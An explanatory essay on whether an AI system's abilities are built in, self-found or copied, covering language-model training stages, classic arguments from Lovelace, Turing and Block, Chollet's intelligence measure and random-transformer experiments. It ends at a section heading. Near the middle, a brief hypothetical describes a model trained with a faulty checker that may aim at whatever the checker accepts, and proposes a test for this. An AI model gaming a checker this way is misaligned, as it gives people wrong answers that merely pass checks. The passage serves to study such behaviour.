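# Are an AI system's abilities its own or copied from capable systems? What the distinction means and how to test it

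## Where an AI system's abilities come from

An artificial intelligence (AI) system's ability, or capability, is something it can reliably do, such as adding numbers, proving theorems or planning a project. One explanation for an ability is that it came from the system's design or from its own search and trial and error. Another is that the system copied it from something that already had it, usually human writers or a stronger AI model whose output it was trained on. People use this distinction when they argue about whether AI can surpass the people and models it learned from, and about how safe it is. The distinction is hard to apply to language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because developers build them in several stages and a single ability can depend on every stage.

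### The making of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network's architecture is the set of layers, connections and rules of computation that engineers fix before training. Almost all current language models use some form of the transformer, an architecture in which the computation at each token can draw on information from earlier tokens. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe transformers with 7 and 32 billion weights in *Olmo 3*. They also released the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage, which makes their work a convenient example to follow.

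Training starts from random weights. The architecture limits what the network can compute, but with random weights a language model outputs gibberish and can't write a sentence or add numbers.

The next stage is pretraining, in which a program feeds the network a very large body of text and scores its prediction of each next token. The usual score is a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. If the text is "2 + 2 = 4", the loss on "4" is about 4.6 if the network gave it a probability of 0.01, and about 0.1 if the network gave it 0.9. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch of text. Ettinger and colleagues did this with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026),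 a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives figures of 32 and 33 trillion tokens for two larger models.

The result is a base model, which continues a text in the style of its training texts, so its abilities depend heavily on what those texts were. After the main run, the Olmo team added a short training phase on 100 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the total. This text was rich in mathematics, code and questions with answers, and during the phase the smaller model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8. The team also included written-out chains of reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. So even a base model may have been trained on much besides ordinary human prose.

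Developers then fine-tune the base model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. The network learns to predict the responses by the same rule as before. This is imitation learning, which means learning to do what another agent does in the same situation from records of its behaviour. Pretraining on human text is a loose form of it too. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the demonstrators were mostly other models. Its fine-tuning data had about 2.25 million examples, with much of the reasoning in mathematics and code coming from QwQ-32B and much of the rest from DeepSeek R1. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. In current practice, fine-tuning on demonstrations is often both imitation and distillation.

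People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written either. Reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward, can use these judgements. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) summarises a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in which human raters rank a model's outputs, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict the rankings, and an RL algorithm adjusts the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

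Ettinger and colleagues replaced it with a cheaper method, training Olmo directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Models again supplied the pairs, with a large one writing the better answer and a very small one writing the worse. The researchers used pairs because fine-tuning Olmo on more of the large model's answers alone lowered its performance, which they took as a sign that it had learned nearly all it could from imitation. The same answers became useful again when paired with worse ones.

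Developers don't need raters when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and code. This method is called RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Suppose the model writes eight answers to "27 + 58" and two of them are 85. The checker gives those two a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the group averages 0.25. In the algorithm that the Olmo team used, each correct answer then counts as 0.75 above average and each wrong one as 0.25 below, and training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, they all score the average, so the model can't learn from them, and the team discards such groups. RLVR therefore requires a model that already succeeds sometimes.

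The larger Olmo model scored 66.2 per cent on the 2025 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, after it was trained to imitate other models' reasoning. Its score rose to 70.7 per cent after training on the paired answers and 72.5 after RLVR. Three more weeks of RLVR raised it to 78.1. These scores show when the model improved but not why, since RL may have made new steps possible or only made the model use old ones more often.

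Distillation can also come last. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for mathematics, coding and other fields, each by fine-tuning and then RL, and used more than ten of them as teachers for a single final model. The student writes a text of its own, and at every token training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the teachers. *DeepSeek-V4* states the quantity to minimise as

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

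π_θ is the student's probabilities, π_Eᵢ is those of teacher i, and wᵢ is the weight the developers give that teacher. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero when they agree. For its previous model, DeepSeek used a round of RL on a mixture of tasks at this stage, which distillation has now replaced entirely. The final model got its skill in mathematics by copying a specialist that had learned some of that skill by trial and reward.

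### Five ways to acquire addition

In 2023 a pseudonymous writer, tailcalled, proposed asking of any AI system design, *Where do you get your capabilities from?* The reasoning is that the world has structure, so the same subtasks are useful again and again. A capable system has solutions to many of them, and some process must have put those solutions there. tailcalled then goes through the candidate processes. Adding two numbers is a subtask small enough to illustrate each one.

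A programmer can write the rules for addition directly into a program. The program adds the last digits of the two numbers, carries a one if the result passes nine, and moves one place to the left. It works on its first run, with no data and for numbers of any length, because the programmer already knew how to add. tailcalled puts ordinary software in this category, along with "good old-fashioned AI", the rule-writing approach of the field's early decades. Labour limits this approach, because there are too many useful subtasks, and many are too complex, for people to notice them all and write each one out.

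A system can learn to do something without anyone who knows the method, by searching for actions that bring about a wanted result. tailcalled calls this consequentialism, which here doesn't refer to the ethical theory. For example, a system might answer "27 + 58" with random numbers and get a reward only for 85. Sums of two two-digit numbers run from 20 to 198, so a blind guess succeeds about once in 179 tries, and a learner that repeats rewarded answers can make progress. With ten-digit numbers the odds are about one in 18 billion, which helps to explain why developers usually run RL on a model that has already learned by imitation. The search also needs some way to recognise 85 as correct. If a program does this, it relies on a programmer's knowledge of addition. Pushing 27 pebbles and 58 pebbles together and counting the heap would check the answer without that knowledge.

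An AI system can skip all this by imitating people, who can already add and have written a great deal. tailcalled's example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In human text, "2+2" tends to be followed by the correct answer, so a network lowers its loss by predicting that answer. It can pick up some arithmetic this way without anyone setting out to teach it. In tailcalled's terms, the sum is a latent variable, something that explains why the text reads as it does but need not be stated in it.

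A network can also learn by predicting recordings of the world that contain no capable agent to copy. For example, a camera might record a weighing scale as stones of marked weight drop onto it. To predict the next reading, a network needs something that works like addition, although no one in the recording adds anything. tailcalled treats this as a separate source of abilities and thinks of what the network learns as a map of how things behave. A search can then use the map to predict the results of an action.

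Human feedback is harder to classify. A rater who prefers "85" to "75" as the answer to a sum does so because the rater can add. tailcalled observes that the ratings behind ChatGPT involved little direct search by consequences. If the model suggested something harmful, raters predicted what would happen instead of trying it, much as a programmer thinks through code before running it. tailcalled does count feedback as proper search when people choose only the goal and reality or a simulation determines what each action causes.

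Some methods combine imitation with further training. In Constitutional AI, a technique from the company Anthropic, a language model judges its own answers against written principles. On tailcalled's reading, the model first learned to recognise harm in a description through imitation, and training then used that ability to steer it away from harmful answers. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a similar method for tasks that no program can check. The model grades answers against rubrics, with few human annotations, and RL improves both its grading and its answering. If such a model's prose improves, part of the improvement comes from its ability to judge prose, which it learned largely from the text it was trained on.

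### Is search the root of all of them?

tailcalled goes further than a list and suggests that consequentialism is the root of all capabilities. One argument is by enumeration: every known method either takes its capabilities from elsewhere, as imitation does, or looks like a form of search. The other rests on the "no free lunch" theorems, results in the theory of optimisation and learning. Averaged over all possible problems, no method does better than any other, so a method can only excel by fitting its particular environment, and information about that environment has to get in somehow. tailcalled concludes that search by consequences seems necessary to bring it in.

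I would not put much weight on the enumeration, because the post defines consequentialism so broadly that it includes evolution, markets and gradient descent. Networks also learn to imitate through gradient descent, so under that definition imitation is consequentialism too. The two can be contrasted only if one separates the process that shaped a system from any search the system carries out when it acts.

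The second argument shows that information must enter the system, but not that it must enter through trial and error. Observation seems to work as well in some cases. For example, a network trained on weather records learns regularities that no agent demonstrated and no one's search selected. A commenter under *Where do you get your capabilities from?* made a similar point, that consequentialism uses models of the world but never produces them. tailcalled mostly agreed, adding that some systems use RL to look for places where their model of the world fails, and so gather better data. Given this concession, prediction looks like a source of abilities in its own right.

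The post also predates reasoning models, the systems from 2024 onward that write out long chains of thought before they answer, and it has no entry for RLVR. Another commenter came close to supplying one, proposing to have ChatGPT work through practice exams and programming exercises and to score it on correctness. This would build a more conventional RL system with GPT as the starting point. The commenter assumed that it would "trivially" make ChatGPT superhuman at any task that can be scored this way. The method was right, including the order of the stages. *DeepSeek-V4* reports an estimated rating of 3206 for its larger model on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, which is a level very few human contestants reach, though I doubt the work involved was trivial.

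RLVR fits tailcalled's scheme well enough as search that starts from imitation, but it makes it harder to say whether a particular model's abilities are its own or copied. The pretraining text of DeepSeek's final model, for example, presumably contained sums that people had worked out and others that ordinary programs had. The final model then copied a mathematical teacher model, which had started from similar text, gone on to demonstrations, and then tried answers and kept what earned a reward. The final model's arithmetic therefore came partly from people and partly from trial and error.

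Abilities from different sources may differ in kind or only in origin. Suppose three systems can add, and each got the ability from a single source: one had addition written into its code, one found it through reward, and one picked it up from text. All three answer 85 to the same problem, but they may perform differently on ten-digit numbers or on a problem unlike any in their past. If they do so because of where their addition came from, then knowing a system's history helps predict what it will do next. Otherwise, knowing the history doesn't help with that prediction.

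## What it could mean for an ability to be a system's own

People who call an AI system's ability its own may mean any of three things, and anyone assessing the claim has to settle which one before looking at evidence. An ability is built in if the system's design contains it before the system sees any examples. It is self-found if the system arrived at it through its own search and feedback, with no one to copy. A system holds an ability as a procedure if it can work out answers it has never seen, not just recall stored ones, regardless of where the ability came from.

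Built in and self-found describe a system's past. Holding an ability as a procedure describes how the system works now. The meanings come apart even for something as small as addition:

| System | Built in? | Self-found? | Held as a procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator with a circuit that adds and carries | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chip that stores the answers to all two-digit sums | Yes | No | No |
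| Learner that discovered carrying through reward | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learner that guessed until it had 500 right answers and kept them | No | Yes | No |
| Pupil who learned column addition from a teacher | No | No | Yes |
| Pupil who memorised 500 sums from a book | No | No | No |

The learner that guessed and the pupil with the book may end up with the same 500 answers, and neither can do a new sum. So a model that learned something by reinforcement learning may still be unable to go beyond what it practised. Being taught by people doesn't necessarily limit a model to reciting, since the pupil who learned column addition can add numbers that no one has added before.

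Holding an ability as a procedure is also a matter of degree. Even column addition requires knowing the hundred sums of two single digits from memory. A network might carry correctly in numbers of up to five digits and fail at six. A useful claim therefore gives a range, as in "this model can add any two numbers of up to ten digits".

### Originating and being taught

An early version of the dispute concerned the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In her notes on the engine from the 1840s, Ada Lovelace said that it had no pretensions to "originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She also pointed out that it could solve a formula no one had ever worked out, provided that someone knew the series of operations to go through. She set out, step by step, how it would compute the Bernoulli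 numbers, a sequence of fractions in which each can be calculated from the ones before. In the terms used here, she granted that the engine would hold its abilities as procedures but denied that it would find any for itself. Later writers often read her more broadly, as denying that machines can do more than repeat.

One of Turing's replies to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) was that the machines she knew of gave her no reason to expect learning, but that this didn't show they lacked the capacity to learn. Babbage's engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital machine. If some digital machine can learn, a suitable program would have let the engine learn too.

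Turing also considered the objection that a machine can never do anything "really new". He replied by asking who can be certain that his own original work was not the growth of a "seed planted in him by teaching". This answers anyone who says that a system's own abilities must have no outside source, because people would fail that requirement too. His reply doesn't show that a given machine develops what it has received as far as a person does.

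Turing answered the claim that machines can never surprise us by saying that they surprised him often, usually because he had calculated carelessly. He thought the claim rested on the mistaken assumption that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. Working out those consequences takes effort and can produce something no one knew. This seems right, but surprise is a poor test of whether a machine has originated anything. Turing had written every step of a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, yet he defied anyone to predict its output for untried numbers.

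Later in his paper, he divides an adult mind into its initial state, its education and its other experience. He proposed programming a child's mind and teaching it, instead of programming an adult's. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", because programmers would then have little to build in.

Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments, but Turing saw a limit to this method. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing and is hit for every wrong guess.

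For example, the sum of two ten-digit numbers has about 18 billion possible values. Someone who can ask yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities needs at most 35 answers to find the right one. A learner that can only guess a value and be told when it is wrong rules out one possibility at a time. Turing therefore also wanted "unemotional" channels, such as a language in which the teacher could give orders. Pretraining gives current language models something similar.

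Turing also described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher. Finding and being taught can therefore overlap, since a pupil can discover a method that no one showed it while someone else decides what counts as success. Turing expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil. Lovelace's phrase about what "we know how to order it to perform" doesn't fit that situation well. The engineers who trained Olmo 3 knew how to run gradient descent, but they did not write the steps by which the network adds.

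In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) defend a modern view similar to Lovelace's. They distinguish the creativity observers can see in a product from the creativity of the process behind it. They accept that systems built on language models already produce new, surprising and valuable things, and cite a formula in theoretical physics that GPT-5.2 derived. But they deny that such systems can yet overturn a field's assumptions. They argue that a language model is a probabilistic model of human language and that everything it does is sampling from within that language.

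A language model, however, gives some probability to every possible sequence of tokens, including sequences that no person would think of. Modelling human language can therefore make a radical idea very unlikely but cannot rule it out. Franceschelli and Musolesi also make an exception for fine-tuning that pushes a model away from what it learned from people. The exception is large, because RL with verifiable rewards reinforces any output that passes the check, whether or not a person would have written it. Experiments, rather than the definition of a language model, are needed to show how far this takes a model beyond its text.

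### Stored answers and working procedures

Lovelace and Turing were mainly arguing about where a machine's abilities come from, while the philosopher Ned Block was concerned with how a machine produces its behaviour. His *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) defends psychologism, his name for the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. According to this doctrine, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them behaves intelligently.

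Block's example is a machine that holds conversations of limited length, say an hour. Its programmers have written out every conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. When a judge types a remark, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine searches for a conversation that begins with the three lines so far. It could talk this way for the whole hour, as sensibly as a person. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence and that all the intelligence it displays is its programmers'.

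One objection is that this argument would apply to any machine, because one could always credit its programmers with its intelligence. Block replied that a test of behaviour alone cannot separate a machine's own intelligence from its programmers', and that the separation is worth making. If the programmers had given their machine a general capacity to reason, they would deserve credit for building it, but the machine would do the reasoning during the conversation. In the table machine, people did all the thinking beforehand. So what Block called a machine's own intelligence is closer to an ability held as a procedure. Programmers can build in such an ability, so the machine does not have to find it itself.

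No one could build the table. If the judge had only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each of 20 turns, the programmers would need 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations. This does not weaken Block's argument about the concept of intelligence, which needs only a possible case, but it does affect how the argument applies to real systems. A network with 32 billion weights is far too small to store such a table, so if it converses sensibly on almost any subject, it must be doing more than looking up whole conversations. Lookup could explain some narrow abilities, though. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a network of that size could easily store all their sums, so a perfect score on two-digit addition is weak evidence that it uses a procedure. A high score on ten-digit addition is much stronger evidence.

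The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point in the parable that opens *Artificial Addition* (2007). The people in it can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their calculators store sums that experts have typed in for numbers from zero to a hundred, so anyone who enters 200 plus 200 gets an error message. Yudkowsky compares these devices to tape recorders, which play back knowledge that came from a process outside them.

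The next day, in *Truly Part of You*, Yudkowsky turned this into a test, which is to ask how one would regenerate a piece of knowledge after losing it. If someone deletes "seven plus six equals thirteen" from the calculators in the parable, it stays lost until a person types it in again, whereas a person who forgets the answer can find it by counting. Yudkowsky's other example is a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket for each sheep that leaves the fold and removes one for each that returns. An apprentice who copies the routine without understanding it will not know what to do after dropping in an extra pebble by accident.

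The test becomes stricter as more knowledge is deleted. Yudkowsky thought he could prove Pythagoras's theorem again if he lost every proof of it. He was less sure he would notice there was a theorem to prove if he lost the theorem too, and he left open whether he could reinvent the idea of proof.

Deleting more also changes what the test measures. If a system loses only the answer to 27 + 58 and produces it again, it has a procedure for addition. If it loses the whole method of addition but can still count, and then works out how to add, it has found addition for itself, even if someone taught it the first time.

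Readers of the posts noticed limits to the test. Some facts do not follow from anything else a person knows, such as the word for "desk" in a foreign language, an example from a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Truly Part of You*, or a person's given name, an example from the discussion *Seq Rerun: Truly Part of You*. A model's failure to regenerate such facts is not evidence of shallow learning. Another commenter, who learned as little as possible by rote and derived the rest when needed, pointed out that deletions would soon make such knowledge unrecoverable. Someone who remembers only an axiom and derives fifty theorems from it loses them all if the axiom is deleted, while someone who also memorised the theorems might be able to work back to the axiom. The result of a deletion therefore depends on what knowledge remains, and anyone judging a system by this test should say what that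 is.

In *Artificial Addition*, Yudkowsky mocked several proposals, including an arithmetic machine that would read natural language and get its knowledge by exploring the Web, and neural networks that people would train without ever understanding how they add. Developers have since done roughly both, and the resulting models can add. He was right that a machine can collect sums from text without learning to add, but wrong if he meant that a machine that starts from text can never get further. Researchers can investigate which of the two has happened in a particular network by looking inside it.

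### Every ability has an earlier source

If an ability must begin in a system to be the system's own, perhaps no ability qualifies. Evolution shaped the human brain, people learn from parents and schools, and earlier mathematicians invented the mathematics that schools teach. A network's built-in design also comes from outside the network, because an experimenter found it by trying alternatives. Turing compared the structure of his child machine to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

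This objection rules out absolute claims about an ability's origin, but not claims relative to a stated starting point. An ability is self-found relative to a given stage if the system lacked it at that stage, received no demonstration of it afterwards, and has it now. Suppose a model starts using a technique for solving equations during RLVR, and that the base model never used it and no demonstration contained it. The technique is self-found relative to the base model. Relative to the random weights at the start of pretraining, it depends on trillions of tokens that people and other programs wrote. Both statements are true, so people who seem to disagree about a model may just be using different starting points.

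The word "lacked" in the definition is still vague. If the base model already used the technique once in a thousand attempts, people will disagree about whether training created the ability or the model already had it. The definition therefore needs a threshold, such as a minimum success rate over a set number of attempts.

The objection does not apply to claims about procedures. Whether a calculator can add 4,812 and 977 does not depend on how far back one traces its invention.

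### Identical weights with different histories

Imagine two files that contain exactly the same weights. One is the product of training on human text. The other is the product of trial and error in a simulated world, and by an absurd coincidence every number came out the same. If the same software runs both files on the same input, with the same random choices, they give the same output. In symbols,

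P(output | input, weights, history) = P(output | input, weights)

Once the weights are known, the network's history doesn't help predict what it will do. Two identical weight files also stay identical after more training, so long as both receive the same training in the same way. So an ability can't be more flexible or more dangerous than a copied one just because the system found it itself. The system's past can affect its behaviour only through what it left in the weights or in other parts of the system, such as stored notes and the tools that the software provides.

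Block's two systems behave alike but process information differently, so he could say that his table machine lacks intelligence. Here the processing is identical too, so nothing in either file could make one file's abilities its own and the other's borrowed. The past may still matter for other reasons, such as deciding whom to pay or credit for an ability, but not for predicting what the network will do.

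In practice, no one can work out a large network's future behaviour from its weights, so its training history remains useful evidence. Suppose that of 100 models that learned from bare sums and answers, 20 can add longer numbers than they trained on, and that of 100 that learned from written-out column addition, 80 can. Someone who knows only how a new model learned should put its chance of having this ability at 20 or 80 per cent, depending on the method. Once they have watched it attempt a thousand new long sums, its training history matters much less for predicting how it will do on the next one. That history may still matter for situations that no one can test in advance, which are often the ones people worry about.

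### Design and data together

The contributions of a model's architecture and its data to an ability don't have to add up to a whole, though people sometimes ask how much comes from each. Biologists have argued about the same question for genes and environment. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, explained the difficulty using two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count how many each man laid, but if one lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, it makes no sense to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of bricks and mortar.

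An invented example shows how this happens with networks. Engineers train two designs on two sets of data and record the percentage of long sums that each model gets right:

| | Answers only | Worked steps |
|---|---|---|
| Design A | 20 | 30 |
| Design B | 20 | 90 |

Going from design A with bare answers to design B with worked steps raises the score by 70 points. If the engineers change the data first, they gain 10 points from the data and then 60 from the design. If they change the design first, they gain nothing from the design and then 70 from the data. Both calculations are correct, so the table doesn't determine how many of the 70 points are due to the data.

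Statisticians can still ask how much of the variation across a population is associated with each factor, usually through analysis of variance. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, distinguishes the two questions. For one trait in one individual, it makes no sense to credit genes or environment more, but across a population one may well account for more of the variation. The answer depends on the population. A survey of current language models, nearly all of them transformers, would find that most differences in ability come from data, size and training. This would not show that the transformer design contributes little, just as a survey of people who all have lungs would not show that lungs contribute little to running.

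*"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited* (Taylor, 2006) criticises Lewontin's own examples for not keeping effects clearly distinct from measurable factors. Observing that crop varieties do differently in different places does not identify which measurable genes or conditions are responsible. Similarly, "design B" and "worked steps" are labels for bundles of features. Design B may do better because it represents the position of each digit more clearly, or only because it has more layers, and the table does not show which.

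So a statement such as "this ability is 80 per cent copied" has no clear meaning unless someone says what the percentage measures. Changing one thing and holding the rest fixed gives a comparison that is clear. In the invented example, giving worked steps to design A adds 10 points, and giving them to design B adds 70.

### Skill discounted by what went into it

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a formula in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that takes account of both what a system starts with and what it experiences. His target is intelligence, which he defines as the efficiency with which a system gains new skills, and not the ownership of any single ability. With some of the subscripts left out, it reads

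I = average over tasks T of [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C P_C · GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ_T is the level of skill the task requires, and ω_T is the value the assessor places on reaching it. C is a curriculum, a course of training after which the system reaches that level, and P_C is the probability of that curriculum. The remaining terms use H(Sol), the length in bits of the shortest program that performs the task at the required level. H(Sol | X) is the number of bits still needed given X.

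- P, for priors, is [H(Sol) − H(Sol | initial system)] / H(Sol). It is the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- E, for experience, adds up the useful new information in the data at every step of training and divides the total by H(Sol). Information is new if the system does not hold it at that moment, so something that it learns, forgets and learns again counts twice.
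- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is H(Sol | initial system, best training solution) / H(Sol). The best training solution is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. GD is the share of the real solution that is still missing from it and from the initial system.

Suppose the only task is to add long numbers, the solution takes 100 bits, and ω_T, θ_T and P_C are all 1. A calculator adds perfectly, but the credit for its skill goes to whoever built it, because it contains all 100 bits at the start. P is therefore 1, E and GD are both 0, and the calculator's score is 0/1 = 0.

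A careful learner starts with 20 of the 100 bits (P = 0.2) and gets the other 80 from its data (E = 0.8). Its training examples are all short sums, and a program that handles only those would lack half of the real solution, so GD = 0.5. The learner scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. A forgetful learner has the same P and GD, but it loses so much information as it learns that its data must supply 380 bits (E = 3.8). It scores 0.5/(0.2 + 3.8) = 0.125. A system that only memorises short sums never reaches the required level, so it has no qualifying curriculum and scores 0.

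P + E cannot fall much below 1 for a system that ends up with the solution, because whatever was missing at the start has to come from the data. Systems differ in how much they waste. The formula also avoids Lewontin's problem by first counting what the initial system contributes and then counting only what the data add, so anything present in both counts as a prior. This convention is reasonable for comparing learners, but it doesn't show how much each source contributed in any deeper sense.

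The formula discounts what is built in and, through GD, gives credit for going beyond the training examples, but it does not separate copied abilities from ones the system found itself. Experience includes both demonstrations and rewards, and a bit of information counts the same whichever one it came from. A model that learned to carry from a textbook can therefore score as well as one that discovered carrying by trial and error.

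No one can calculate the score exactly either, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given job. In the same paper, Chollet offered a practical substitute called ARC, a set of small visual puzzles intended to be unlike anything a system had practised on.

### What would count as a difference in kind

If copied and self-found abilities differ in more than their past, the difference has to appear in what systems do, most directly in how they handle new problems. The systems compared should do equally well on familiar problems, because otherwise the better one may just have had more practice. If both get 99 per cent of three-digit sums right, but on ten-digit sums one gets 95 per cent and the other 5, they are probably not adding in the same way. Attributing this to how they learned would require many such pairs that differ in little else. The new problems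 also have to be new to both systems, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the Web.

A system might also keep improving after outside help stops. Turing compared most minds to a pile of nuclear fuel too small to sustain a chain reaction, because an idea that enters such a mind leads on average to less than one further idea. In a few minds, each idea leads to more than one, and a whole theory may grow from it. If every idea produces 0.8 others on average, a single idea from outside yields five in total, counting itself, and then the process stops. At 1.2, the process has no natural end. Turing asked whether someone could make a machine that works like those few minds. Yudkowsky expressed a similar idea when he wrote that a thought whose source you contain can grow along with you.

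One could test for this by cutting off new text and demonstrations and seeing whether the system's abilities still increase. A program that marks answers right or wrong also counts as outside help, because it supplies information, even if only one bit at a time. But a system that can subtract could check for itself that 58 + 27 = 85, by taking 58 from 85 and seeing whether 27 remains. If it corrected its errors that way and then managed longer sums, it would have improved without outside help. It would have worked out more of what followed from the facts it already had, which is the kind of work that Turing thought people undervalue.

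Goals are the hardest difference to establish. Suppose a faulty checker accepts any answer that ends in 5. A model that learned from people's sums will answer 27 + 56 with 83, and a model that trained with this checker may answer 85. The second model might only have a habit of ending answers in 5. To find out, one could tell both models, without further training, that the checker now accepts only answers that end in 7. If the model that trained with the checker switches to 87, it seems to be aiming at whatever the checker accepts. If the model that learned from people switches just as often, then how the models learned to add has made no difference to their goals, at least on this test.

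## What a network's design can do before it sees examples

To test directly whether an ability is built into a network's design, researchers can give the network random weights, leave them fixed and measure what it can do.

A language model with random weights fails every ordinary test, but this proves little because nothing yet links its outputs to the words they stand for. The network might carry out something like addition internally and have no way to process the question or output the answer. Researchers therefore often train a small part of the network, usually its input and output, and leave the rest random. To interpret the score, they need to compare it with the scores of other networks. A fully trained copy shows how well the same design can do the task, and copies with even less training show how much the trained part contributes. A different architecture, trained in the same limited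 way, shows whether the result depends on this design or would hold for any large random network.

### Searching for designs that need no training

In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (2019), Gaier and Ha trained no weights. A program searched through network designs and scored each one by giving all its connections the same random value and measuring its average performance. The search found small designs that could do several reinforcement learning tasks with these shared random weights. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that the networks reached about 92 per cent on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits on which guessing scores about 10 per cent.

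The skill of these networks is built into their wiring. But the search that produced the wiring had tested its candidates on the task, so feedback shaped the design instead of the weights. The networks also failed in Gaier and Ha's tests when each connection had its own random value, as in an ordinary network before training.

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* describes a way to get results from a network without changing its random weights. The method gives every connection a score, keeps only the connections with the highest scores, and adjusts the scores during training. But choosing which connections to keep is still a form of training, guided by the examples.

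### Training only the two ends of a transformer

A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adds another list that encodes the token's position. The middle layers transform these lists and pass information between positions. An output layer turns the final list into probabilities for the next token. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, gave all these parts random weights, then trained only the token and position lists and the output layer. In their network for ten-digit addition, this meant training about 104,000 weights and leaving the 25.2 million in the middle layers unchanged.

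The experiments used four tasks. The first was to add two ten-digit numbers, written with the last digit first so that carrying runs from left to right. The second was addition modulo 199, in which the count returns to 0 after 198. The third was to find the value that followed a given marker earlier in a sequence, and the fourth was to judge whether a string of up to 60 brackets balances. The table gives the median percentage of correct answers on test problems over ten random starts. Width is the length of the lists of numbers that the network works with, and an LSTM is an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time.

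| Task | Ends trained, width 1,024 | Ends trained, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 | Fully trained LSTM, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit addition | 100 | 26.6 | 100 | 67.5 | 53.0 |
| Addition modulo 199 | 100 | 1.3 | 100 | 97.2 | 100 |
| Finding a marked value | 100 | 7.5 | 100 | 12.0 | 99.5 |
| Balancing brackets | 100 | 87.3 | 92.3 | 100 | 100 |

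The wide network with frozen layers solved all four tasks. It can't have done the long sums from memory, because it trained on only about 10 million of some 8 × 10¹⁹ possible problems. It beat the fully trained transformer only on brackets, and that probably means little, because Zhong and Andreas attribute the transformer's lower score to imperfect training settings.

Width made a large difference. A wide random network does many different calculations at once, and the trained input and output layers can pick out the few that are useful. Zhong and Andreas supported this explanation by having frozen networks imitate small random transformers. The error rose sharply once the imitated transformers were more than about 12 numbers wide.

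The researchers also took the results as a sign that the transformer design is especially suited to such tasks, partly because it beat the LSTM at long addition. But they trained the whole LSTM instead of freezing it and training only its input and output layers, so the experiment can't show whether other random networks would do as well.

The frozen layers helped much less when the task depended on facts. Zhong and Andreas made up 262,144 arbitrary associations, each linking a pair of numbers to a third, and trained narrower networks to memorise them. The fully trained network learned 81 per cent of them, while the one with frozen layers learned 5 per cent. They also trained networks on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With frozen layers, the loss was 2.64, which corresponds to a typical probability of 7 per cent for the correct next token. Full training reduced the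 loss to 1.35, which corresponds to a probability of 26 per cent. The frozen network's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic, but they made little sense.

### How much the trained ends bring in

Zhong and Andreas conclude that some abilities are present in a transformer before training and need only a suitable encoding of the input and output, though finding that encoding may be a large part of the work. When they trained only the output layer on addition modulo 199, the network got 48 per cent of its practice sums right but 0.4 per cent of new ones, about the same as guessing. It had stored some answers without learning to add. It learned to add when they trained the input layer as well.

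The trained input layer had arranged the numbers in circles, like the hours on a clock face. Adding modulo 199 then amounts to turning through two angles, one after the other. The random network did not start with this arrangement, so the examples must have supplied it. But the input layer cannot add two numbers, because a number's embedding is the same whatever number is beside it, so the frozen layers must do the adding. As with Lewontin's bricks and mortar, we cannot sensibly say what share of the adding belongs to the input layer and what share to the frozen layers.

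The network for ten-digit addition has few trained weights, but a rough estimate from the memorisation test suggests they could hold a method of addition. In that test, the trained ends stored 0.41 bits per weight, and nothing in the design could have helped because the associations were random. At that rate, the ends of the addition network could store about 43,000 bits, far more than a short program for column addition needs. The estimate is crude because the memorising network was narrower, but it shows that training even a thin layer can bring in an ability from outside.

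A wide random network contains addition only in a weak sense, because it also contains many other calculations, most of them useless, and without examples there is no way to tell which one to use.

### Practising on brackets before reading English

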